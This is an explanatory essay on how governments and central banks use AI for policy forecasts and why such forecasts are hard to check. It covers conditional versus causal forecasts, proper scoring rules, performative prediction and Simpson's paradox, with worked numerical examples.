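# AI policy forecasts that governments cannot check: the risks and how to test them

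## What a policy forecast claims, and how governments use AI to make one

Policy forecasting means estimating what will happen in an economy or a society so that a government can decide what to do. Central banks forecast inflation before they set interest rates, and ministries forecast the costs and benefits of a reform. Economists have used mathematical models for this for decades, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work. Machine-learning models predict next quarter's inflation, and language models gather evidence on what a policy achieved in other countries. Whether an official should act on the result depends a good deal on whether anyone could find out that it was wrong, and that depends on what kind of claim it is.

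### One decision and three claims

Suppose a central bank's committee must decide whether to raise its interest rate or hold it where it is. A higher rate makes borrowing dearer, which tends to slow spending and, after a while, price rises. The committee's staff might put any of these sentences in front of it:

- Inflation will be 4% a year from now.
- Inflation will be 4% a year from now if the bank holds rates.
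- Holding rates, instead of raising them, adds one percentage point to inflation.

They sound like three ways of making the same point. They aren't, and the committee would have to check each one differently.

"Inflation will be 4%" is an unconditional forecast, which states what will happen without specifying a policy. Anyone can check it a year later, when the statistics office publishes the inflation rate. But the forecaster has had to guess what the central bank will do in the meantime, and the 4% figure doesn't show what that guess was.

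"4% if the bank holds rates" is a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if the bank adopts a given policy. It can be compared with the outcome if the bank holds rates, but not if the bank raises them, because then the situation it describes never arose.

"Holding adds one point" is a causal forecast, a statement of what difference a policy would make, all else being the same. It compares two inflation rates, say 4% if the bank holds and 3% if it raises. The bank will see only one of them. The other is the counterfactual, what would have happened under the policy the bank did not adopt. Anyone checking the forecast has to approximate the counterfactual, perhaps with data from other countries or an experiment, and then argue that the approximation is close enough.

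Subtracting one option's conditional forecast from another's can mislead a government about the effect of choosing between them. Central banks, for example, raise rates when they see inflation coming, so in the historical data rate rises may well be followed by high inflation. A model that has learned this pattern could forecast more inflation after a rise than after a hold. Both conditional forecasts might be quite accurate, but if the committee took the difference between them as a causal forecast, it would conclude that raising rates causes inflation.

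*Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves the world's central banks. The model applies the transformer, the neural network design behind language models, to economic figures instead of words. Koyuncu and colleagues started from MOIRAI, a general model for data that run over time, and trained it further on a BIS collection of 4,925 series from 63 economies. BISTRO can produce both baseline forecasts and scenarios, which shows how small the difference between them can be in practice. For a baseline forecast, the user supplies past values of inflation and of anything else that seems relevant. For a scenario, the user also fixes the future path of another variable, and the model forecasts inflation to match. Koyuncu and colleagues tested this on US inflation with oil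 prices set 3% lower, 3% higher and 9% higher than they really were. The 9% rise moved the inflation forecast more than proportionally.

The economists state that the gap between baseline and scenario "reflects historical co-movements in the data, not causal effects". But a few pages later they write of the effect of oil prices on inflation and label the scenarios "counterfactual". If economists can move from correlation to causation within a single careful paper, a hurried official with a chart probably will too. Confusing the two matters more for interest rates than for oil, because the people who set interest rates look at the same data the model uses.

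### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often give a probability instead of a single figure, such as a 70% chance that inflation will be above 3% next year. One forecast of this kind can't be right or wrong, so many of them have to be checked together. Calibration means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

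Calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster is useful. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten events, seven of which happen, is perfectly calibrated. Each event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each that did not scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the average is 0.21. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would score by answering 50% every time. A second forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that did not would score 0.01. The second forecaster is slightly underconfident, and so not perfectly calibrated, because every event given 90% happened, but is much more useful to anyone making a decision.

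The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports some other probability *q* expects a score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. Reporting 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The calculation assumes that the forecast does not change the true chance, which is a safe assumption for weather but doubtful for inflation.

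Scoring a forecast requires a definite answer, recorded as 1 or 0. Forecasters say that a question resolves when it gets one. A question about next year's inflation resolves whatever the bank does. A question about inflation if the bank holds rates resolves only if the bank holds them, and a causal forecast about a single decision never resolves.

### What governments do with AI as of late 2026

Since the end of 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB) has used a machine-learning model to help prepare its Governing Council's monetary policy decisions. Four ECB economists disclosed this in April 2026, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). The model is a quantile regression forest. A decision tree splits past data into finer and finer groups, one variable at a time. A forest combines many such trees, each built from a different part of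 the data, and the quantile version estimates a range of possible outcomes and how likely each is. The inputs are around 60 variables that ECB staff were already watching, including inflation expectations, cost pressures and financial conditions, according to Crowdfund Insider's *European Central Bank (ECB) Leverages AI for Real-Time Inflation Risk Tracking* (2026). Staff first used the model to forecast short-term inflation and later extended it to "nowcasting" GDP, which means estimating current output before the official figures are available.

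These are unconditional forecasts, so the ECB can check them by waiting for the outcomes. EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, reposted a chart in which ECB staff compare the model's 2025 forecasts of core inflation (which excludes energy and food) with the official projections and the actual outcomes. The first-quarter forecasts are dated 17 October 2024, 29 November 2024 and 28 January 2025, so a reader can tell what staff could have known each time. Crowdfund Insider also says the model identified wages and firms' selling-price expectations as the main drivers behind revisions to the projections during 2025. A "driver" in a forest model is a variable that moves the forecast, and comparing forecasts with outcomes does not test whether that variable moves inflation.

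Sources differ on how common this is elsewhere. In SEACEN's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2025), a survey of 19 Asia-Pacific central banks, economic analysis and forecasting is the leading use of AI, at 95%. (Some 11% reported no current use at all, so the 95% presumably either excludes those banks or includes planned uses.) By contrast, more than 60% of the central banks surveyed by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, said that AI did not yet support their core operations, and those that did use it mostly summarised data or scanned markets, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. SUERF's *Implementation and governance of artificial intelligence in central banks*, from a European forum on money and finance, finds that most of the reported uses are experiments and few are in day-to-day operation.

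More recent figures suggest that central banks are using AI more, but mostly for work other than setting interest rates. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), central bank economics departments rated the impact of AI on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023. Yet central banks expect the most from AI in cybersecurity and far less in monetary policy, according to a BIS finding that CEO Magazyn Polska's *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (2026) reported in October. Most likely, AI has spread among the economists who prepare the analysis but has barely reached the committees that vote on it. The ECB seems to be ahead of the typical central bank.

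Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are at an earlier stage. In *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, the BIS expected central banks to begin with "copilots" that assist staff and only later to hand narrowly defined tasks to agents. A year later, the tools for that second phase exist. Perez-Cruz (2026), in *MaRCo@BIS*, describes plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library, which an off-the-shelf coding agent can read to run econometric analysis for a central banker. The verified dictionary presumably keeps the agent from inventing its own specifications. At the Bank of Italy, Bruno (2026), in *Agentic AI*, worked through two simple examples of agents that help with economic policy briefing.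 At the US Federal Reserve, Vilán (2026), in *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally*, used language models alongside semi-structural models, which are part economic theory and part statistical fit, to assess monetary policy across countries. All three are research or demonstrations. They show what a central bank economist could now do, but they don't show that any rate decision has relied on such work.

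Governments' use of AI for policy is patchier outside central banking. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* cites a 2023 index in which 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes and only 33% to improve the design and implementation of policy. The gap may well have narrowed since. In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta has built Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports pilots with 10 users at the Cabinet Office and 40 at the Department of Health and Social Care. The users worked on live policy questions, so some of the output has probably been used in advice.

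Policy Atlas makes no forecasts itself, but it supplies the raw material for causal forecasts: what an intervention achieved elsewhere, how strong the research behind it is, and whether Britain offers the same conditions for success. One researcher at the health department told Nesta that the tool had saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but none in understanding and weighing it. Even finding evidence involves judgement. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) ran 63 United Nations documents through four ways of using language models to read policy texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, so whoever picks the method shapes the evidence that ministers will see.

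Some proposals are even further from use. Mulgan (2026) observes in *Knowledge Twins* that every part of government rests on some model, stated or not, of what causes what. He wants governments to build "knowledge twins", which would bring data, research, foresight and practitioners' tacit knowledge together in one place, and he expects them to evolve over the next decade.

### The case for using them

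People who favour these tools mostly cite advantages other than accuracy. The economists at the BIS argue that they must build a traditional forecasting model for each task, whereas BISTRO can take on a new country or variable without retraining. The ECB's model can pick up nonlinear relationships, and it gives the risks on either side of the central forecast. The officials Nesta interviewed worried that policymaking was too narrow. A former deputy director at the Cabinet Office spoke of "the parochial nature of UK policy" and hoped that AI would bring in a wider set of ideas before a department settles on the options it already knows.

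Laura Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, makes the argument for AI forecasts that is hardest to dismiss, which compares them with how governments make policy without AI. She has worked in Downing Street, and writes that more than once she watched "four blokes from the same school" produce a policy overnight for announcement in the morning. She also says some policymakers prefer interventions whose effects are so distant or diluted that nobody can tell whether they worked. The objection that AI forecasts are hard to check therefore needs to be weighed against how well human forecasts are checked.

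Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that the UK Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. It split the probation service in two and gave low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, to be paid by results. Probation staff objected, and in 2016 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to any one company, so the ministry was paying for results it could not adequately measure. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, which more than cancelled the gain. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

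The £10.4 billion figure was a causal forecast, and the obvious way to test it was a pilot that reformed probation in some areas and compared them with areas left unchanged. Without a pilot, even the conclusion that the reform failed is less certain than it sounds. Blaming the reform for the 22% rise assumes that the rise would not have happened under the old probation service, which nobody could observe. The flaw in the payment scheme can be shown without that assumption, and anyone could have spotted it in advance from the dates on which the data arrive.

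In the probation case, people did ask the awkward questions and the ministry pressed on, although Gilbert blames failures like this on nobody asking them. An AI tool can certainly ask such questions cheaply, but another warning would have helped only if somebody had been obliged to answer it. An AI estimate of the benefit would also have faced the same two-year wait and the same missing comparison as the ministry's own figure. The example is therefore better evidence that AI has a low standard to meet than that AI meets it.

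### Two obstacles to checking

Suppose staff forecast inflation of 4%, the interest-rate committee raises rates in response, and inflation a year later is 3%. The forecast missed by a point, but it may have been exactly right about where prices were heading before the rate rise, and useful for that reason. Publishing a forecast can also change inflation without any decision by the bank, if firms and unions use it to set prices and wages. A forecast whose publication or use changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative forecast. The later inflation figure reflects both the forecast and everyone's reaction to it.

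The other obstacle would remain even if the staff kept their forecast secret. When the committee chooses whether to hold or raise interest rates, it needs to know what inflation would be under each option. It can only take one of them, so it never learns what inflation would have been under the other, however long it waits.

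## Finding out whether a forecast changes what it predicts

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) contrasts predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit, with forecasts about people, who may hear a forecast and act differently because of it. Its main example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the queue frightens others into joining it. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, which makes the initially false rumour true within a couple of days.

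A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believed it, and a self-defeating forecast fails for the same reason. Merton mentioned the second kind in a footnote and called it a suicidal prophecy. A recession forecast could be either. Firms that read it may put off hiring and bring the recession on, or the government may cut taxes in time to prevent it.

Either effect makes a forecaster's track record hard to interpret. Whoever spread the rumour about the bank seems to have been right because the bank closed, while the economist whose warning prompted the tax cut seems to have raised a false alarm. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. This is hard to tell from outside, because a bank that was going to fail anyway also has worried depositors. He argues that the people involved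 in a self-fulfilling prophecy usually misread it too, because they think their belief is a response to the facts when it is partly the cause.

### Whether a correct forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing one could make it false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes two 1954 papers that answered him by proving that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved this for the price of a commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon proved it for election polls.

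Let *f* be the published probability of a recession and *g*(*f*) the true probability once people have read the forecast. A correct forecast is a fixed point, where *g*(*f*) = *f*. At least one exists if *g* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. When *f* is 0, *g*(*f*) can't be lower than *f*, and when *f* is 1, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere between 0 and 1, inclusive.

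Suppose *g*(*f*) = 0.1 + 0.6*f*. The chance of a recession is 10% if the published forecast is zero, and each ten-point rise in the forecast alarms businesses enough to raise the true chance by six points. If staff publish 10%, the true chance becomes 16%. If they then publish 16%, it becomes 19.6%, and repeating the process gives 21.8% and 23.1%. The sequence approaches 25%, where the forecast is correct because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. A forecaster who knew *g* could publish 25% immediately and be well calibrated, but nobody looking at the record could tell that 15 of the 25 points came from the forecast itself.

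This kind of trial and error may never find a correct forecast, even when one exists. If *g*(*f*) = 1 − *f*, then 0.5 is correct, but staff who start with a forecast of 0.1 will revise it to 0.9, then back to 0.1, and so on forever.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to calculate the fixed point directly, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. In the recession example, if half as many firms take notice, the 0.6 becomes 0.3 and the correct forecast falls from 25% to about 14%.

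His own model gives more hopeful results in some situations, because the people in it revise their expectations after each error. He divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a forecaster who could predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how much people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on the forecaster's credibility, and a fully believed forecaster can publicly make a correct forecast of something that was unpredictable in private.

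Economists have disagreed about how much the 1954 result covers. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found that in his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Another objection is that Simon's proof treats votes as continuous, although they come in whole numbers. This hardly matters for an electorate of millions, but it matters a good deal for a committee that will either raise interest rates or leave them alone.

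### When officials act at a threshold

Suppose officials stimulate the economy only if the published probability of a recession exceeds 50%, and that the stimulus cuts the true probability from 80% to 10%. No published forecast can then be correct, because the true probability is 80% after any forecast of 50% or less and 10% after any higher one. An economist who honestly reports the 80% risk without stimulus will see a recession one time in ten, and one who assumes the stimulus will happen and reports 10% will see a recession eight times in ten.

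The Brier score is little help here. Publishing exactly 0.5 gives the best expected score available, 0.25, which a forecaster who knew nothing could also get. Publishing 0.51 scores almost as well, at 0.26, but leaves the country with a 10% chance of recession instead of 80%.

Perdomo proves that even with jumps like this, a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated. In this example the forecaster would publish 0.50 in four cases out of seven and 0.51 in the other three. Recessions would then follow in (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 7, or exactly half, of the cases. An auditor who rounded the forecasts to the nearest ten points would find them perfectly calibrated. But publishing 0.51 every time would have cut recessions from half of cases to one in ten. Perdomo gives his own example of this problem, in which a calibrated forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.25. No fixed forecast could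 do worse, and always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would give an error of 0.01.

He also shows that a forecaster can learn such a forecast from experience, without knowing *g*, but this guarantee isn't much use to a ministry. By his bound, passing a single calibration check to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at least 19,000 forecasts, or nearly 4,800 years of quarterly forecasts. Such bounds tend to overstate the number needed, but even 400 quarterly forecasts take a century. It is more practical to ask for the two conditional forecasts, 80% without a stimulus and 10% with one.

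A threshold can also produce more than one correct forecast. Suppose firms ignore any published probability of recession below 0.4, leaving the true chance at 0.1, but all cut investment if the figure is higher, raising the chance to 0.7. Both 0.1 and 0.7 are then correct forecasts, and the forecaster's choice determines which comes true. Staff who keep revising their forecast to match events will end up at 0.1 if they start below the threshold and at 0.7 if they start above it. Publishing 0.7 instead of 0.1 would make a recession seven times as likely, yet the forecaster's record would look excellent. Choosing between the two is a policy decision, but probably nobody would notice that staff had made it.

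### Retraining a model on its own effects

Forecasting teams regularly retrain machine-learning models on recent data, and if people have been acting on the old model's forecasts, those data include its effects. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed the consequences in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution the model induces, which is the pattern of cases and outcomes that appears once people act on its forecasts. A loss function, such as squared error, measures how wrong the model is in each case. A model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). Changing θ therefore changes both the forecasts and the distribution they are scored on.

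A model can be the best in two senses. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that would result from using that model.

The stable and optimal forecasts differ in the recession example with *g*(*f*) = 0.1 + 0.6*f*. The stable forecast is the fixed point, 0.25, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is 0, with a better expected score of 0.10. A forecast of 0 is false, since the real chance is then 10%, but publishing it calms firms, which makes a recession less likely and the outcome less uncertain. Here the false forecast also happens to be good for the country. In the example with two correct forecasts, the best-scoring forecast could easily be bad for the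 country. If the higher figure were 0.95 instead of 0.7, publishing it would score 0.0475, better than the 0.09 for publishing 0.1, so any forecaster rewarded for accuracy would be tempted to publish the higher figure.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution induced by the model can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters, θ. γ measures how sharply the loss function curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the function's slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

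For a single recession probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope of *g* must always stay within some limit below 1 in size. A slope of 0.6 meets this condition, and the gap to 0.25 shrank from 0.15 to 0.09 to 0.054, as the theorem requires. The 1 − *f* example has a slope of exactly −1 and cycles forever. A threshold has no limit on its slope, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example of one where retraining alternates between 1 and 0. They can construct a case in which retraining never settles if any of the theorem's conditions fails.

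Dozens of papers have since built on this framework. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that stability is much easier to verify than optimality. A model's owner can check stability by retraining the model on current data and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, the owner would have to know what would have happened under every model that nobody used. A good enough simulation of people's reactions would supply this, but any errors in the simulation could make the result wrong.

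Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that the basic framework has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first. The reassuring forecast of 0 depends on that assumption. If a few recessions followed forecasts of 0, firms would presumably stop listening. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) models a group facing a shared risk, whose members decide whether to trust forecasts based on their past accuracy. In that setting, searching for stable and accurate forecasts was very likely to lead to the lowest social welfare. This might happen because a forecast that too few people will cooperate discourages the rest from cooperating, which makes the forecast accurate.

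Researchers disagree about what a forecaster should do about such effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, follows the philosopher Donal Khosrowi in describing two camps. One would model people's reactions and correct for them, while the other would accept that forecasts change outcomes and use this to do good. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, since correcting for the effect may give up its benefits, while using it lets the forecaster's values shape the model and may damage the model's credibility. For a government forecast, using the effect looks more dangerous to me than correcting for it, if only because a statistics office caught publishing false forecasts, even helpful ones, would have trouble being believed about anything else.

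### Accurate and harmful

Suppose a hospital treats all its patients, and a model trained on its records predicts that 30% of the frail patients will survive and 80% of the others. Doctors respond by withholding treatment from anyone with a predicted chance below 50%, and survival among frail patients falls to 10%. The model's discrimination, meaning its ability to separate patients who live from those who die, improves because the gap in survival between the two groups has grown from 50 percentage points to 70. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would see an improvement, even though 20 more of every 100 frail patients died.

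*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that decisions based on a model can harm a group of patients even though the model discriminates well after doctors start using it. A calibration check would give a warning at first, since the model predicted 30% survival for frail patients and only 10% survived when doctors withheld treatment. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will correctly predict 10%, which gives doctors a reason to keep withholding treatment. The model is now stable and well calibrated, and later records will not reveal the harm because the hospital no longer treats any frail patients.

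It also follows that good calibration throughout is a bad sign in a model that is supposed to improve decisions. If a model was well calibrated before anyone used it and still is afterwards, using it can't have changed the outcomes it predicts. (The 25% recession forecast is no exception. Before publication the true chance was 10%, so it would have been badly calibrated.)

The hospital needs to compare using the model with not using it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this difference the deployment effect, and notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework can't express it because it assumes some model is always in use. Among the frail patients, the deployment effect is a 20-point fall in survival. A ministry could harm towns in much the same way if it forecast which of them would recover from a factory closure and invested only in those.

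### How large the effect is

Merton's own example fits the evidence rather poorly. Economic historians have used records of American banks from before federal deposit insurance to test whether a bank's finances predicted its failure. Biggs reports that runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time. In the panic of 1893, historians could not distinguish banks that suspended and later reopened from banks that survived unscathed by looking at their finances. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 that Merton used as his setting, the banks that failed already differed from the survivors in their underlying finances. Large depositors, who knew more about the banks' positions, kept their confidence in the solvent ones.

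Experiments in schools and hospitals have found clearer effects. Researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. Under the most favourable conditions, this raised the pupils' IQ scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to put 63% of them above the median of the other pupils. Statistical studies suggest that the effects of teachers' expectations fade in later years.

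In ordinary drug trials, where patients know they may be getting a placebo, the placebo reduces pain by 0.27 standard deviations compared with no treatment. When researchers told patients that the placebo was an effective painkiller, it reduced pain by 0.85 standard deviations. The difference probably comes from how firmly the patients believed in the treatment. Palacio-Vera made a similar point about forecasts, that the same published number can have quite different effects depending on who believes it.

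The best-known claim that a model changed a whole market concerns the Black–Scholes–Merton model, which prices options, or rights to buy or sell something later at a set price. (This Merton is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who argued that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. MacKenzie separates three degrees of influence: people use a model, using it changes what they do, and the world comes to resemble the model. De Unánue and Sobrino place machine-learning systems in government at the second degree or higher. That may be right, but this classification doesn't measure how large the change is. Showing that the options model reached the third degree would also require some idea of how option prices would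 have behaved without it.

None of these studies measured how a published government forecast affects an economy, so applying 0.32 or 0.85 to inflation would be guesswork. A forecaster can ignore the effect if it is small enough. With a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.6, the correct recession forecast would be 10.5%, and staff who published 10% would be wrong by half a percentage point, far less than the usual error in such forecasts.

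A government could estimate a forecast's effect across many separate cases, such as schools or job centres, by releasing forecasts for a random half of them, withholding the rest and comparing outcomes. Biggs warns that such experiments tend to give a lower bound on the effect, because people who suspect an experiment believe what they are told less firmly. A finance ministry can't run this experiment with a recession forecast because a country has only one economy. Comparing quarters that had pessimistic forecasts with quarters that had optimistic ones wouldn't isolate the effect either, since forecasters are pessimistic when they already see trouble coming.

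### What to ask about a particular forecast

An official who has no estimate of the effect can still get a rough idea of it by asking who will see the forecast, who will act on it and how soon. Publication matters most when readers can act easily and could lose a lot by waiting. Bank depositors, for example, will withdraw their money on a rumour they only half believe. A firm deciding whether to cancel a factory is in a different position and will probably want better evidence.

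Keeping a forecast confidential removes only the effects that come from the public reading it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that rates a loan applicant as risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default even if they never see the rating. Similarly, a forecast that goes only to an interest-rate committee can change inflation through the committee's decision. It helps to know whether the people who act on a forecast respond gradually or only when it crosses a threshold, because with a threshold there may be no forecast that would still be correct after they respond, or there may be several. It also helps to know whether they want the forecast to come true. When a recession forecast is announced to both officials and firms, the officials will try to prevent the recession, while firms protecting themselves may help to cause it.

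Timing may be the easiest of these to establish. When the European Central Bank's model estimates GDP for a quarter that is already over, nobody can change the answer, so staff can check the estimate knowing that it did not affect the result. The bank's own decision is also unlikely to affect next month's inflation, because interest rates take longer than that to affect prices, although firms could change their prices sooner. A forecast of inflation in two years' time gives the committee, firms and unions time to respond, perhaps more than once. The committee also needs this forecast most, because it covers the only inflation that a change in interest rates can still affect.

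## Asking for a forecast under each policy option

An economist may be unable to publish a correct recession forecast if officials stimulate the economy whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. If a recession is 80% likely without a stimulus and 10% likely with one, publishing 80% would trigger the stimulus and lower the chance to 10%, while publishing 10% would leave it at 80%. The economist can avoid this problem by publishing both figures and the policy each assumes. Both remain correct however officials react, because the reaction only determines which figure applies.

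*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this remedy can be trusted. In its simplified Covid example, policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of a large wave of infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing it always comes, so any single figure is wrong, as with the stimulus. But the forecaster can say that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers who want few infections then choose distancing, no wave comes, and the forecast is right.

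### What makes a conditional forecast safe

Boeken and colleagues prove that publishing a conditional forecast cannot make it wrong if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy and nothing else influences both the policy and the outcome. The chance of a wave under each option is then the same whatever the forecaster publishes, so there is exactly one correct conditional forecast. They also prove that if either condition fails, and the forecaster knows only which things affect which, a correct forecast is not guaranteed to exist. A particular case may still have one, just as a single recession forecast may have a fixed point.

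Their real-world example is the set of temperature projections that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes for different emissions scenarios. The example fits at least the first condition of the theorem well, because a published projection can affect temperatures only by changing emissions, and each scenario already specifies those. Economic forecasts usually fit this condition less well.

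A conditional forecast can also be right about the option that officials take and wrong about the one they reject. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every option that officials might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the options they certainly won't take. In the Covid example, policymakers are sure to choose distancing, so people can see that no wave followed, but not whether a wave was certain without distancing. If the true chance had been only 20%, the record would look the same, and the country would have imposed distancing to remove a modest risk.

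Experts who make conditional forecasts can also be hard to judge. The economist John Cochrane defended "hedgehogs", experts who explain most events with one big idea, after they did badly in Philip Tetlock's tests of political forecasting. According to Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), he argued that their strength is understanding causes, and therefore making conditional forecasts, which Tetlock's tests had not captured. That may be true of some of them. But an expert who keeps warning about the effects of a policy that the government never adopts has no track record to judge.

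### How the remedy breaks down

Publishing a forecast may affect the outcome directly. Suppose a central bank announces that inflation will be 4% if it holds interest rates and 3% if it raises them. Unions that expect a hold ask for bigger pay rises because of the 4% figure, and inflation under a hold comes out at 4.5%. There may be a figure for each option that would still be right after unions react to it, but to find it the bank's staff must know how unions respond, which the conditional forecast was meant to make unnecessary. The staff could add pay to the conditions and forecast inflation if the bank holds rates and pay rises by 5%, since the theorem allows for several conditions. But the committee sets interest rates and not pay, so this forecast would be less useful to it.

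A vague policy option causes a different problem. "Social distancing" could mean closing schools or putting up posters. If the chance of a wave is 10% with closures and 50% with posters, a forecaster who can't tell which is meant might say 30%, which is wrong for both. A vague option can also mean that the forecast still affects the outcome, because ministers can decide what the option means after seeing the forecast. They might close schools if it is frightening and print posters if it is mild.

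Outcomes need to be defined with the same care. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the newsletter of a play-money betting site, gives the example of a question about which president would be more likely to go to war with Venezuela. If the small print counts an attack on any ship that has left Venezuela as war, the question will resolve on something other than what most readers mean by war.

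Officials may also carry out the policy differently from what the forecaster assumed. For example, parliament might approve a stimulus in March that reaches households only the following winter. The results could then be used to check a forecast for "a stimulus approved in March", provided the forecaster had allowed for delays, but not a forecast for "a stimulus paid by June". Approval is usually the better condition because officials control it. Asking about prompt payment could also make the policy look better than it is, since governments that pay on time are probably better run in other ways.

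### A correct forecast that gives bad advice

Suppose the economy is weak in half of all years and strong in the other half. Without a stimulus, the risk of recession is 60% in a weak year and 10% in a strong one. A stimulus lowers these risks to 40% and 5%. Officials can see which kind of year it is, and they use the stimulus in 90% of weak years and 10% of strong ones. Over 400 years, the expected record would be:

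| | With stimulus | Without stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Weak years | 72 recessions in 180 years (40%) | 12 recessions in 20 years (60%) |
| Strong years | 1 recession in 20 years (5%) | 18 recessions in 180 years (10%) |
| All years | 73 recessions in 200 years (36.5%) | 30 recessions in 200 years (15%) |

The figures for all years are correct conditional forecasts, and they would prove well calibrated if checked against the record. But they make it look as though a stimulus more than doubles the risk of recession, when it lowers the risk in both kinds of year. Recessions are more common in years with a stimulus because nine in ten of those years were weak to begin with. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

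If officials took the 36.5% and 15% as advice, they would stop using the stimulus, and recessions would rise from about 26% of years to 35%. The 15% forecast for years without a stimulus would also become wrong, because those years would now include all the weak ones. This is why the theorem requires that nothing else influence both the policy and the outcome, as the state of the economy does here.

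The remedy is to forecast weak and strong years separately. In a weak year, officials would compare 60% with 40%, and in a strong year, 10% with 5%. If they want a single comparison for a standing policy, they can weight the two kinds of year by how common they are overall, instead of by how often each gets a stimulus. The risk is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% if they never stimulate, and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5% if they always do. So the stimulus cuts the risk by 12.5 percentage points on average, whereas the raw figures showed an increase of 21.5. Researchers write the raw figure as P(recession | stimulus) and the corrected one as P(recession | do(stimulus)), where "do" means someone imposes the policy regardless of circumstances.

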